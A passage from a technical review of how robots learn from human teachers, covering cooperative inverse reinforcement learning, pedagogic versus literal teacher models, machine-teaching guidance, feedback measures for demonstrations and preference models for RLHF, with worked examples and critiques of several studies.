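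Suppose the robot sees only the demonstrations and considers the goals equally likely. Under both models, x1 can only mean A and x3 can only mean B, so the models differ only about x2. Model 1 treats x2 as uninformative, so it gives the true goals in the three x2 observations a joint probability of (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3 after x2, so its joint probability is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148. Model 2 therefore infers the goals better, even though it predicts the demonstrations worse. The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would give about 0.099 and reverse the conclusion, but it should be 2 because x2 occurred with goal B twice.

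The example works because Model 2's mistake about x2 happens to compensate for a second error. The robot considers goals A and B equally likely, but B occurred twice as often. A robot that knew how common each goal was would do just as well on these data with Model 1.

The same thing can happen when the robot is right about how common the goals are. Suppose the owner in the grass example usually stops to look at her phone, whatever the rule about the grass. A model that predicts the stops but makes her equally likely to take the pavement under either rule may predict her walks quite well, but a robot using it will never learn the rule. The robot can still learn the rule from a model that is badly wrong about the phone if the model is right about the pavement, because Bayes' rule uses only the differences between goals, and an error that is the same for every goal cancels out. A designer who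 has demonstrations with known goals can check directly how often the robot infers the goal correctly. Milli and Dragan warn that fitting a model to infer goals is harder than fitting it to predict behaviour.

### When the person and the robot share a task

The case for a richer teacher model is strongest when the robot has to help while it is still learning. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe this as a game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. They prove that acting as if she were alone is not the person's best strategy.

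Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solve such games for a person who makes Boltzmann-style errors. She chooses whatever should lead to the best result for the team, without setting out to teach. Informative actions help the team because a robot that understands her is more useful. The robot takes this into account when it interprets her actions, which Fisac and colleagues call being pragmatic.

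In one of their simulations, the person wants soup, but the robot initially infers that she wants salad. At her second turn, she waits. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot given the same actions fails to work out the recipe. With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pedagogic person and pragmatic robot made the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a literal pair. With a very erratic person (β = 1), the figures were 29 and 24 per cent.

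Those percentages come from changing the person and the robot together. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) varied them separately in a similar cooking task with four recipes. They also varied whether the person made errors and whether the robot expected errors. The table gives the share of meals prepared correctly.

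| Simulated person | Pedagogic robot, expects no errors | Pedagogic robot, expects errors | Literal robot, expects no errors | Literal robot, expects errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic, some errors | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, some errors | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Most of the benefit came from the person teaching pedagogically. With a pedagogic person, a literal robot that expected no errors did as well as either pedagogic robot. The robot's model mattered mainly when the literal robot expected errors, presumably because it then dismissed some of the person's signals as mistakes. Small gaps in the table are probably noise. With a literal person who makes no errors, the literal robot that expects no errors should in theory do at least as well as any other robot, but it scored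 70 per cent and the pedagogic robot scored 74.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot in which 12 people, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with both kinds of virtual robot. The pedagogic robot did clearly better than the literal one with five possible recipes, and about the same with two, three or four. Each person tried each number of recipes once per robot, so the five-recipe result comes from 12 attempts with each robot. Ten of the 12 preferred the pedagogic robot, but the experimenters had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was only an "observer". Many said they had behaved similarly with both, which suggests that some people teach even when the robot doesn't expect it.

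### Learning from the examples a teacher passes over

Better evidence that a robot can use people's teaching comes from a setting where the teacher's options are easy to list. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues had people teach a learner which squares of a 5-by-5 map were good, bad or neutral. In each round, the teacher saw the learner's current beliefs and ten squares, each with an arrow showing which way to go, and picked the most helpful arrow.

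A naive learner adjusted its estimates to fit the chosen arrow. The teacher-aware learner did the same, then adjusted them again towards rewards that would explain why the teacher had chosen this arrow over the other nine. It learned significantly better than the naive learner on all five maps. The extra adjustment did not help when a simulated teacher picked arrows at random, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the learner over-interpreting the examples.

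The teacher-aware learner benefited here when people were teaching, but the pedagogic robot in Milli and Dragan's test did not. This may be because these teachers chose from ten visible options and could see what the learner still had wrong. Someone who draws a route across a grid has far more options, and a model of why they chose that route can be wrong in far more ways.

### Goals that a literal robot cannot recognise

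In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), Lazarski and Fisac identified tasks in which a literal robot prevents people from getting what they want, however well they act. In one such task, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, and the first two are already stacked. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. A tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

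Let b be the robot's initial belief that the person wants the wide shape. A literal person who wants it must place her block at the side, while one who wants the tall shape is equally likely to place hers at the side or on top. After seeing a block at the side, the literal robot's belief in "wide" can therefore rise no higher than

2b / (1 + b)

If b = 0.2, the robot's belief in "wide" reaches only one third. It still considers "tall" more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts her block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and also completes the tall shape, so no move of hers produces the wide one. This happens whenever b is below one third, even if the person never makes a mistake.

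A pragmatic robot assumes that the person chose where to put the block in order to inform a literal robot. Someone who wants the tall shape does best to start on top, because even a literal robot will then be certain. The pragmatic robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean "wide", and its belief in "wide" rises towards 1 if the person reasons reliably, but less if they don't. If b = 0.2 and the person imagines a literal robot with β = 1, Lazarski and Fisac's formulas give a belief of 31 per cent when the person's own β is 1 and 71 per cent when it is 5. Only the higher belief is enough to change what the robot builds.

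One round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy if every goal has best actions that no other goal shares, and using those actions as signals does not reduce the team's reward. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only in simulation, and they leave tasks where one action is best for several goals to future work.

They also answer Milli and Dragan by arguing that a pragmatic robot, even if its model is inaccurate, responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. In the block example, suppose 20 per cent of people want the wide shape and the rest want the tall one. The literal robot always builds the tall one, so it satisfies 80 per cent of people, whether they are literal or pedagogic. The pragmatic robot satisfies everyone if they are pedagogic and reason reliably, but only 60 per cent if they are literal, because half of those who want the tall shape start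 at the side. These results follow the order that the theorem requires. However, someone whom the pragmatic robot misunderstands can start on top next time, while someone who wants the wide shape can never get it from the literal robot. Which robot is better depends on whether people will have the chance to learn from its mistakes.

The person and the robot could also settle on different conventions. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The mathematics also allows a convention in which blue means red, which works if both sides expect it. People tend to converge on the obvious pairing, but in a task without such clear cues, the person and the robot may find different pairings obvious. The robot would then confidently do the opposite of what the person wanted, much as SABL did when it assumed the wrong meaning for silence.

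### How much a small error matters

Hong and colleagues proved that a tiny error in the teacher model can lead to a very wrong reward. For example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and numbers closer to a hidden value θ are better. The true θ is almost 0, but the person enormously overvalues a tiny range of numbers next to 1, and their single demonstration falls in that range. The learner's model of the person is right about everything except this quirk, so the learner concludes that θ is about 1.

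The model counts as nearly right only if the sliver is so thin that the person would almost never land in it, but the example assumes that they did.

The reassuring bound on the reward error multiplies the divergence between the person and the model by 2/c, where c measures how sharply the probability of a person's actions changes with the reward parameters. If very different rewards would lead to nearly the same behaviour, c is small and the bound is weak.

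The guarantee can also be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence for a person who undervalues the future. In a grid like theirs, with five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98 in the model, the limit is 1,200 for a person whose own discount factor is 0.9. A model that treated all five actions as equally likely could never diverge from anyone by more than 1.6. The size of the limit is therefore almost no use to a designer, although the limit does correctly shrink as the model improves.

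In three small grids and a game about landing a spacecraft, Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated chance, undervalued the future, misjudged the craft's acceleration or were still learning to play. Small errors in the learner's model of these people produced small errors in the reward it inferred. Hong and colleagues then collected landing attempts from ten people, who often crashed because they failed to allow for gravity, and trained a program to imitate the group. As they gradually changed the learner's model from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the learner's estimate of where the people were trying to land improved.

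Improvement was easy in this test because each step blended in more of the right answer, whereas a designer guessing at people's habits may correct one error and introduce another. The learner also had only one number to infer, and the imitation averaged ten people into one, so the test left out the individual differences that hurt the pedagogic robot.

Hong and colleagues' theorem shows that the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward falls as the model improves, but the error itself may not fall at every step. The theorem therefore doesn't support their conclusion that refining the model will steadily improve the inferred reward, and it is compatible with Milli and Dragan's nine observations. A slightly better model may not help, though a much better one eventually should.

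### What nested inference costs

A literal robot has to work out how a person would act alone under each candidate reward function. A robot that plans for a pedagogic person also has to consider how she will react to its beliefs, which depend on how it expects her to act. The original method for solving the cooperative game searches through every rule that assigns one of the person's actions to each goal. With three actions and two recipes as goals, there are 3² = 9 such rules, and with six recipes there are 729. The method has to combine each rule with each of the robot's own actions at every step of the plan.

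Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this work. Because the person knows her goal, the robot can calculate the value to her of each of her possible actions under any plan it considers, and ignore all the other rules. In the cooking task with two ingredients, the old method took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and ran out of memory at four. The new method took 0.11 seconds for three recipes and 0.31 seconds for six. It also works for people who make errors, provided the robot knows how their choices depend on the value of each action.

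The general problem is still hard. Fisac and colleagues note that planning under this kind of uncertainty remains intractable in the worst case, and Malik and colleagues say they are still far from handling the continuous movements of a real robot. The methods that need less computation restrict the problem. Lazarski and Fisac's calculation grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions on each side, but it works only on tasks that meet their two conditions. Yuan and colleagues stop after one round of reasoning about the teacher, which lets their learner handle rewards with continuous values.

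A new task needs a new list of candidate goals, a new plan, and another check of whether teachers can give useful signals without losing reward. It is harder to determine whether a new user teaches at all, and the coloured-tile data suggest that this varies from person to person. A software update that replaces a literal robot with a pedagogic one can also cause trouble, because the new robot may draw firm conclusions from the habits of an owner who has never tried to teach.

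Milli and Dragan suggest instead keeping the robot simple and helping people become more pedagogic. In Malik and colleagues' simulations, most of the gain came from making the human more pedagogic. This doesn't help the person who wants the wide shape from a literal robot that has already settled on an answer.

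## Guiding people towards better examples and demonstrations

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) left the learner unchanged and gave people teaching guidance, which means instructions on what examples to show a particular learner.

### The smallest set of examples

Suppose a robot has to learn which objects fit in its hand. Their widths are whole numbers of millimetres from 1 to 100, and everything up to 63 fits. The robot is told that there is a single cut-off, and places it between the widest object that has fit so far and the narrowest that has not. To be sure of the cut-off, it has to see both the 63 and the 64 millimetre objects. If the objects arrive in random order, that takes about 67 of them on average. If the robot chooses the objects itself, it can halve the remaining range each time and needs at most seven. A teacher who knows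 the cut-off needs to show it only two, the 63 and the 64.

A teaching algorithm finds such a set by working out which candidate rules each example would eliminate, then looking for the fewest examples that eliminate every rule except the right one. The teaching dimension of a class of rules is the number of examples needed to teach its hardest rule, and it is two for cut-offs. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows, but some classes of rules have faster methods.

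People rarely find the two-example solution by themselves. In an earlier experiment that Cakmak and Thomaz describe, most people who taught a cut-off started at the two extremes and alternated between them, and nobody went straight to the boundary.

### From an algorithm to an instruction

In the first of their own experiments, people taught a virtual robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. The faces had up to 16 features, each with two possible values. An angry face, for example, has brows with raised outer ends and a downturned mouth, and the other features don't matter. The robot starts with the assumption that some fixed combination of features defines the category, and has to work out which combination it is.

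Four examples are enough to teach the category of angry faces. The teacher first shows an angry face, then a second angry face with all 14 irrelevant features reversed, which proves that none of them matters. The teacher then shows two faces that are not angry, each differing from an angry one in a single relevant feature. In general, a category with r relevant features takes r + 2 examples, or one fewer if every feature is relevant.

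The guidance turned this into steps. The teacher shows one angry face, then changes everything that doesn't matter and shows the result. Next, the teacher changes one feature that does matter, shows the new face, restores the feature, and repeats with the next feature that matters. The same steps work for any category of this kind.

Half of the 160 participants received the guidance. All were competing for a bonus, which would go to the person who trained the best robot with the fewest examples. But only 17 of the 80 unguided teachers gave examples that left the learner with only the correct rule, compared with 41 of the 80 guided ones. After the number of examples that the best strategy needs, the learner could correctly classify 39 per cent of faces with unguided teachers and 82 per cent with guided ones. It gave no answer for the rest, because it answered only when it was certain. Guided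 teachers also finished sooner.

Without guidance, people commonly changed the features one at a time, including the irrelevant ones. This would suit a human pupil, who might not notice 14 changes at once, but it wastes examples on a learner that compares every feature.

Only 17 of the guided teachers followed the steps perfectly, although 57 said they had no problems. Those who reported difficulty all pointed to the faces that were not angry, because they had to remember what they had already changed and put it back. Cakmak and Thomaz had found a similar weakness in their earlier study with the robot Simon, in which 24 people taught without guidance. Twenty-two began with a positive example, as the best strategy does, but only about a third of the negative examples were as informative as they could be. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore propose that the person give the two positive examples and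 the robot then ask about one feature at a time. This would take the same number of examples and leave the person with less to remember.

### Advice for learners without a known best strategy

For many learners, no efficient algorithm for optimal teaching is known. For these, Cakmak and Thomaz used the rule of thumb that examples should be varied and close to the border between the two categories. They tried it on the faces, on photographs of polar bears and other animals, and on Greek letters drawn with a mouse, where the learner had to tell alphas from the rest. The animal and letter learners used the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new item the label of the most similar example in memory.

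With the faces, the looser advice was better than none but worse than the steps. People who received it did not know how many examples to give or when to stop, and on the category with eight relevant features they took slightly longer than unguided teachers. With the animals, guided teachers were ahead after five examples, but the gap disappeared by the end because there were only 50 photographs and unguided teachers could show more of them. With the letters, guided teachers had trained a more accurate learner by the time they stopped.

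The animal learner compared only colours, and the instructions explained this. Even so, several guided teachers chose a particular photograph of a panda as an example that was easy to confuse with a polar bear. A person could easily confuse the two, but the photograph was far from the border by the learner's measure. Teachers can therefore follow the advice and still choose an unsuitable example if the learner measures similarity differently from people.

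The face experiment highlighted the relevant features on the screen, so participants did not have to work out which ones mattered. Without that help, an owner who wants a tidy room but cannot list what makes it tidy would not know which things to change.

### Measuring how well someone demonstrates

For demonstrations of movements, Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, define two measures. Efficacy is the share of the situations in the task that the robot can handle after the lesson, and efficiency is efficacy divided by the number of demonstrations:

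ε = |R ∩ B| / |B|

η = ε / |b|

B is everything the robot should be able to do, R is everything it can do, and b is the set of demonstrations. If a robot can pick up 80 of 100 plants after four demonstrations, its teacher has an efficacy of 0.8 and an efficiency of 0.2. If four more demonstrations enable it to pick up all 100, efficacy rises to 1 but efficiency falls to 0.125, so a teacher who stops early scores higher on efficiency.

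In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm by hand through a flat maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting area, which the researchers represented by 140 points. Without feedback, most people gave too few demonstrations, and the median efficiency was 7.6 per cent. The median rose to 13.4 per cent when people saw a picture after each demonstration showing the robot's predicted successes in green and failures in red. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next raised it to 14 per cent, but this further gain was not significant.

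The paper calls the rise from 7.6 to 13.4 an improvement of about 180 per cent, but 13.4 is about 1.8 times 7.6, which is an improvement of 76 per cent. It also presents the three conditions as successive phases and does not mention varying their order, so practice could explain some of the gain.

The second experiment took place at a plant nursery, where 36 workers taught a full-size robot arm to lift plants out of a tray with 100 positions and drop them in a bin. The workers were in four groups of nine, and each person taught the task three times. Here the feedback came from watching the robot try the task. The first group saw no attempts while teaching. The second saw the robot repeat the task it had just learned, and the third chose which plants it should try. For the fourth, the robot attempted the plants in the four corners and the centre after every demonstration. The last two columns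 are group totals.

| Feedback while teaching | Average efficiency | Demonstrations that added little | Plants left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| Repeat of the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Attempts the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Five fixed test plants | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

Watching the robot on the five test plants almost eliminated redundant demonstrations. Repeats did not show people whether the robot could handle other plants, but they helped with slips. Nobody in that group demonstrated on a different plant from the one they had selected, a mistake that occurred three or four times in each of the other groups. People who chose their own tests did little better than people with no feedback, so novices may need help with testing as well as teaching.

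The five tests also took a lot of time. Each attempt lasted about 25 seconds, so one round took more than two minutes of a session limited to 15. Even if demonstrating had taken no time, only seven rounds would have fit.

If the totals in the last column cover all 27 sessions in each group, the robots with five test plants ended up unable to handle about 31 per cent of the 2,700 plants, compared with 18 per cent for the group without feedback. The teachers in the five-plant group were the most efficient, but their robots were the least capable. Sena and Howard suggest that these teachers stopped too soon or ran out of time, and still regard this condition as the best because each demonstration taught the robot more. An owner who had fifteen minutes and needed the whole tray cleared would probably disagree. A map of the tray marking the robot's likely failures might have given people the same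 information in seconds, much as the picture of the maze did.

### Does better teaching last?

Feedback costs less in the long run if people eventually teach well without it. Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, tested this with 32 people and a simulated pendulum driven by a motor. The learner had to find two numbers, k and d, in the rule

torque = k × sin(angle) + d × speed

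One skill was to swing without slowing down, and the other was to move quickly to a position without overshooting. For each lesson, the teacher used sliders to choose two combinations of angle and speed, and the computer supplied the correct torque for each, plus a small random error. The experiment tested people's choice of examples, not their ability to perform the movement.

Each example can be drawn as an arrow whose coordinates are sin(angle) and speed. If both arrows have length one and ω is the angle between them, the quality of the pair is

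score = 100 × |sin ω|

The best pair of arrows is at right angles and scores 100. One example might have zero speed, so its torque depends only on k, while the other has sin(angle) = 0, so its torque depends only on d. If the second arrow is only ten degrees from the first, the pair scores 17. The learner then has to work out d from a small difference between two similar examples, so an error of 0.1 in the second torque becomes an error of nearly 0.6 in d.

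Everyone first taught both skills without a score. One group then saw the score while teaching the first skill again, and could adjust the sliders as often as they liked before submitting. Their scores rose by an average of 39 points, while the control group's fell by 4. The robot's movements also became more accurate than the control group's, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

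Both groups then taught the two skills again without seeing a score. On the first skill, the guided group returned to within 3 points of its starting score. On the second skill, for which nobody had seen a score, the guided group scored 35 points higher than before, while the control group scored 1 point lower. Aoyama and Howard conclude that people retained little of their improvement on the skill they had practised, but carried it over to the other one.

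That combination is strange, especially because the score depends only on the angles and speeds, so a given pair of examples earns the same score for both skills. Someone who understood the principle, or just remembered where to put the sliders, should have done well on both. With so few people and such varied scores, one of the two results may well be due to chance. Even if the transfer is real, the test of it was easy because both skills had the same right answers.

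Hou and Eiben (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, used a second task that differed more. Their 26 participants used a joystick to show a simulated arm how to push a cube past an obstacle to a goal. They gave ten demonstrations from starting positions they chose, ten from positions the robot requested, and ten more from positions they chose. They then gave ten demonstrations of the second task, which added another obstacle.

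For half the participants, the robot followed a curriculum, asking for demonstrations that started close to the goal and then gradually farther away. For the other half, it used an existing method called EARLY, which asks for demonstrations where the learner is most uncertain. The curriculum group needed less than half as much time for the guided demonstrations and had a median of 5 failed attempts, compared with 11 in the EARLY group. When participants went back to choosing positions themselves, the trained robot's median success rate was 90 per cent in the curriculum group and zero in the EARLY group. On the new task, the median rates were 45 per cent and zero.

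Each group's demonstrations trained that group's own algorithm, so these gaps combine any effect of the teaching with any effect of the algorithm. In a separate test, Hou and Eiben gave the algorithms demonstrations from the same expert. The curriculum learner reached 100 per cent on the first task and over 90 per cent on the second, while EARLY reached about 40 per cent on both. Much of the difference between the groups could therefore have come from the algorithms, and training one algorithm on both groups' demonstrations would show how much.

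The change within each group is more informative. The median improvement from before the guidance to after it was 15 percentage points with the curriculum and zero with EARLY. Some of the 15 points may come from practice with the joystick. Seven of the 13 people in the curriculum group also reported that they had started choosing increasingly hard positions. Five of the 13 in the EARLY group had changed their strategy too, often without understanding why the robot asked for help where it did.

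The evidence for transfer is weaker, because nobody taught the new task before the guidance, which leaves no baseline for comparison. Aoyama and Howard's experiment was better designed here because it measured both skills in advance and had a control group that received no guidance. The later lessons followed soon after the guided one in both studies, so neither shows whether an owner would still teach better a week later.

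### Robots that show what they expect

Sophie, the simulated kitchen robot, looked at the objects it was considering, so its teachers could see where it needed help. This works when the robot acts and the teacher watches. During a demonstration the teacher acts, so Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, had the robot indicate what it expected the teacher to do next. This feedback adds almost no time because the robot gives it during the demonstration.

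In an online experiment, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring in the bin of the same shape. When the teacher picked an object, the learner moved towards the bin it predicted and then received the right answer. Everyone taught once without this feedback and then once with it.

The effect of feedback depended on the learner's initial bias. When learners began with a strong bias towards the nearest bin, teachers who received feedback noticed the problem, showed more objects from the outer ring and got better results. Learners that began with no bias learned equally well with and without feedback, though feedback helped people judge their progress more accurately.

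A third type of learner could not represent shape, so it could never learn the outer rule. Feedback made its performance worse. People saw it fail on outer objects and kept demonstrating them, and the extra examples presumably disturbed what it had learned about the inner ones. But these teachers gained a more realistic idea of what the learner could do with outer objects. An owner who knows that a robot cannot sort by shape can avoid relying on it for that.

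Huang and colleagues then repeated the task with a real PR2 robot, which had the bias towards the nearest bin and turned its head towards the bin it expected. They did not explain the head movements to the 17 students who taught it. Nine worked out that the gaze reflected the robot's beliefs, and they taught better with it than without it. The other eight thought the robot was checking where the object had come from, or nodding, and did not improve. Practice alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the gain, but the groups are small and the researchers could form them only after the experiment. The robot also turned its head more slowly when it was less certain, but almost nobody noticed.

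### Comparing what people intend with what the robot learns

A teacher can also succeed by accident and draw the wrong lesson from it. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had people teach a virtual robot a puzzle similar to sudoku, with tokens that differed in colour, shape and size. The robot learned from sets of three tokens. Three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three tokens of different shapes taught it that shapes should differ. With each set, the teacher typed, in at most ten words, what they were trying to teach, and a language model compared this with what the robot had learned.

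Suppose someone wants to teach a robot "large" but shows it three small tokens, so it learns "small". Telling the teacher that the robot has learned something would encourage them to continue in the same way, whereas feedback based on what they meant to teach would be negative.

The 150 participants were divided equally into three groups. Those given feedback on their intentions taught 80.9 per cent of the concepts, compared with 73.4 per cent for those told only whether the robot had learned anything and 68.3 per cent for those given no feedback. Feedback on intentions was clearly better than no feedback, but its advantage over the simpler feedback was only just significant, and only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any difference will go the expected way.

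Richter and colleagues interpret the faster progress as a sign that people understood the robot better, but the participants' own answers do not support this. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, people who received feedback on their intentions gave an average answer of 2.06 out of 5, slightly lower than the other two groups. The feedback may have steered them away from bad methods without showing them why those methods were bad.

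The published formula for the score also conflicts with one of the paper's examples. The formula is 1 minus the fraction of learned concepts that the teacher intended, so 0 is a perfect match. In the example, the teacher intends to teach different shapes and different colours, but the robot learns only about colours. The formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, but the paper reports 0.5, which comes from dividing by the number of concepts intended. If the experiment used the printed formula, teachers who conveyed half of what they intended were told they had done perfectly.

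### Adapting to a robot that is not learning

People respond to signs of learning even when there is no learning behind them. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies and classified them by coupling, which is how closely the robot's learning follows the teaching. Their scale has four main levels:

| Coupling | When the robot learns |
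|---|---|
| None | Never, whatever the teacher does |
| Singular | Once, after the teaching is over |
| Iterative | After each episode or part of the task |
| Step | Continuously during the interaction |

Hybrid levels cover robots that combine several learning processes. The review places each study on the scale twice, once for how the robot learned and once for how its learning would have appeared to the teacher.

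In several studies without any coupling, the robots followed scripts, so people's teaching had no effect on them. Even so, the robots' gaze and apparent responsiveness led people to exaggerate their movements, change their timing and adjust their demonstrations. None of the 20 studies used pure step coupling. In the study that most resembled it, the robot's gaze suggested continuous learning, but its model never changed.

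A robot's behavior can improve teaching even when it gives a misleading impression of how the robot learns. In another of the studies, a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations but did not learn until the session was over. Its teachers placed more importance on varied demonstrations than people whose robot stayed in place, and it learned better than the stationary robot. They may have misunderstood when it was learning, but its movements guided them towards examples it could use.

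Dallas and colleagues describe the review as preliminary. The studies come from a single reference list, and the reviewers inferred how teachers saw the learning from how each study presented it. Even so, it is fairly safe to conclude that displays should reflect what the learner has actually learned. Huang and colleagues calculated the learner's movements from its actual beliefs, so teachers who responded to the movements were responding to those beliefs. By contrast, a robot that nods after every demonstration may encourage its owner to keep refining lessons that it discards.

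### Teaching sets for reward functions

The teaching algorithms so far find examples for rules and simple movements. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026), Larian, Lin and colleagues compute small teaching sets for reward functions, using demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, corrections and emergency stops. The reward has to be a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of steps and how many of them touch a rug.

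Each piece of feedback limits what the weights can be. Suppose the laundry robot loses 1 point of reward for each step and an extra p points for a step on a rug. In the hall, the robot can cross the rug in one step or take a detour that adds three steps. If the owner demonstrates the detour, p must be at least 3, but further demonstrations in the hall cannot show whether it is 4 or 40. In the bedroom, the detour adds five steps and the owner walks across the rug, so p must be between 3 and 5.

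Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward uncertain. Their algorithm therefore starts by choosing environments that rule out different reward functions, then picks informative, low-effort feedback within each. With the same budget, robots taught this way lost much less reward in new environments than robots whose teaching was spread uniformly.

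The best kind of feedback depends on how much of it the learner will get. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrow down the reward most, because each one shows that every chosen action was at least as good as the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow it down most, because they can rank routes that no sensible person would demonstrate. For example, a comparison could ask about the direct route across the hall and one that wanders for ten extra steps. This assumes that people answer comparisons as the learner expects, which they may need training to do.

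The calculation also assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes and that the algorithm is given the true weights. If an owner could state those weights, the robot would not need a lesson. The computed sets are more useful for judging real lessons and advising teachers. An owner can follow a suggestion such as "show me in two rooms where the detours differ in length" without knowing any weights. Cakmak and Thomaz report that in separate work they had already turned a near-optimal teacher for inverse reinforcement learning into a rule of thumb, with benefits similar to those in their other experiments.

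### When the learner changes

Each pairing of a learner with a class of concepts needs only one set of teaching guidance. A new teacher can read it in a few minutes, and a new concept of the same kind needs no new guidance. Everyone gets the same instructions, so this takes less work than coaching based on a model of one teacher's errors.

Guidance that works for one algorithm can fail when the algorithm changes. Suppose someone follows the steps for the angry face and gives the four ideal examples, but a software update has replaced the learner with a nearest-neighbour one that counts how many features differ. Each of the two faces labelled "not angry" differs from the second angry face in one relevant feature and shares all 14 of its irrelevant features. A new face that isn't angry but shares more irrelevant features with the first angry face than with the other three examples will be closest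 to that first face, so the learner will label it angry. This happens to about 40 per cent of faces that are not angry, all of which the old learner would have classified correctly.

The vaguer advice to vary the examples and stay near the border is more robust, since it helped with both kinds of learner in Cakmak and Thomaz's experiments. But it was less effective than the steps on the task they were written for.

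Some of the feedback methods also depend on knowing the target in advance. Sena and Howard needed a list of the situations in the task and a test for success in each. Richter and colleagues needed a list of every concept the robot had to learn. Aoyama and Howard's score works without knowing the target skill, but somebody has to specify the features the skill depends on. An owner teaching a chore that nobody anticipated would have none of these.

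Showing the teacher what the robot expects is easier to transfer to a new algorithm. The robot uses its beliefs to predict the teacher's next action, and the teacher shows the right answer by continuing the demonstration. Any algorithm that can make this prediction can provide the same display, although the teacher still has to know what the robot's glance means.

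## Training people to follow the algorithm's preference model

Cakmak and Thomaz told people which examples to show a learner. Researchers can also teach people how to judge what a robot has done, so that the algorithm interprets their answers correctly. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this idea most directly in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In their version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two short paths, and the learner uses a preference model to infer a reward function from their choices. The researchers kept that model fixed and tried to make people's choices fit it. Their revised paper, published in 2026, added two follow-up experiments.

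### Three ways to score a path

Suppose a delivery van on a grid loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which ends the trip. The goal is five moves away. On path A, the van makes three moves straight towards the goal and finds no coins. On path B, it makes three moves directly away from the goal and collects two coins, which do not reappear. Which path is better?

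The most common preference model uses partial return, which is the sum of the rewards along the path:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Path A scores −3 and path B scores −3 + 2 = −1, so partial return favours B. The model turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

This is the Boltzmann teacher with two options and β = 1. It predicts that a person will pick path B 88 per cent of the time.

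Regret measures how far each move falls short of the best one available:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the most the van can expect to earn from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the most it can expect if it takes action a first. COACH's advantage compares an action with the learner's usual behaviour, whereas regret compares it with the best possible behaviour. When every move has a predictable result, the sum simplifies to

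regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

The start is five moves from the goal, so V*(start) = 50 − 5 = 45. Path A ends two moves from the goal, where V* is 48, so its regret is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0. Path B ends eight moves away, where V* is 42, so its regret is 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4. Lower regret is better, so the model scores each path by minus its regret and predicts that a person will pick path A 98 per cent of the time.

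The third score is the change in expected return:

change in expected return = partial return + V*(end) − V*(start)

For the two paths above, the change in expected return is the negative of the regret. The two scores differ only when chance affects the result. Suppose the van is ten moves from the goal, so V* is 40, and it enters a tunnel. Half the time the tunnel comes out next to the goal, and half the time at a sheep, which loses the van 50 points and ends the trip. Entering loses 1 point, so Q* is −1 + ½ × 49 + ½ × (−50) = −1.5. The regret is therefore 41.5, whether or not the van is lucky. But if it is lucky, the change in expected return is −1 + 49 − 40 = 8. A safe step towards the goal scores zero on both measures, so someone who judges by regret will prefer it to the lucky gamble, while someone who judges by change in expected return will prefer the gamble.

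A learner that assumes the wrong score will misinterpret the choice. If a person picks path A because it heads for the goal, a learner that assumes partial return may infer that coins are bad, because both paths take three moves and only path B collects coins, two of them. If a person picks path B for its coins, a learner that assumes regret may infer that a coin is worth more than 3 points, because only then would two coins outweigh the six extra moves.

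### Which score untrained people use

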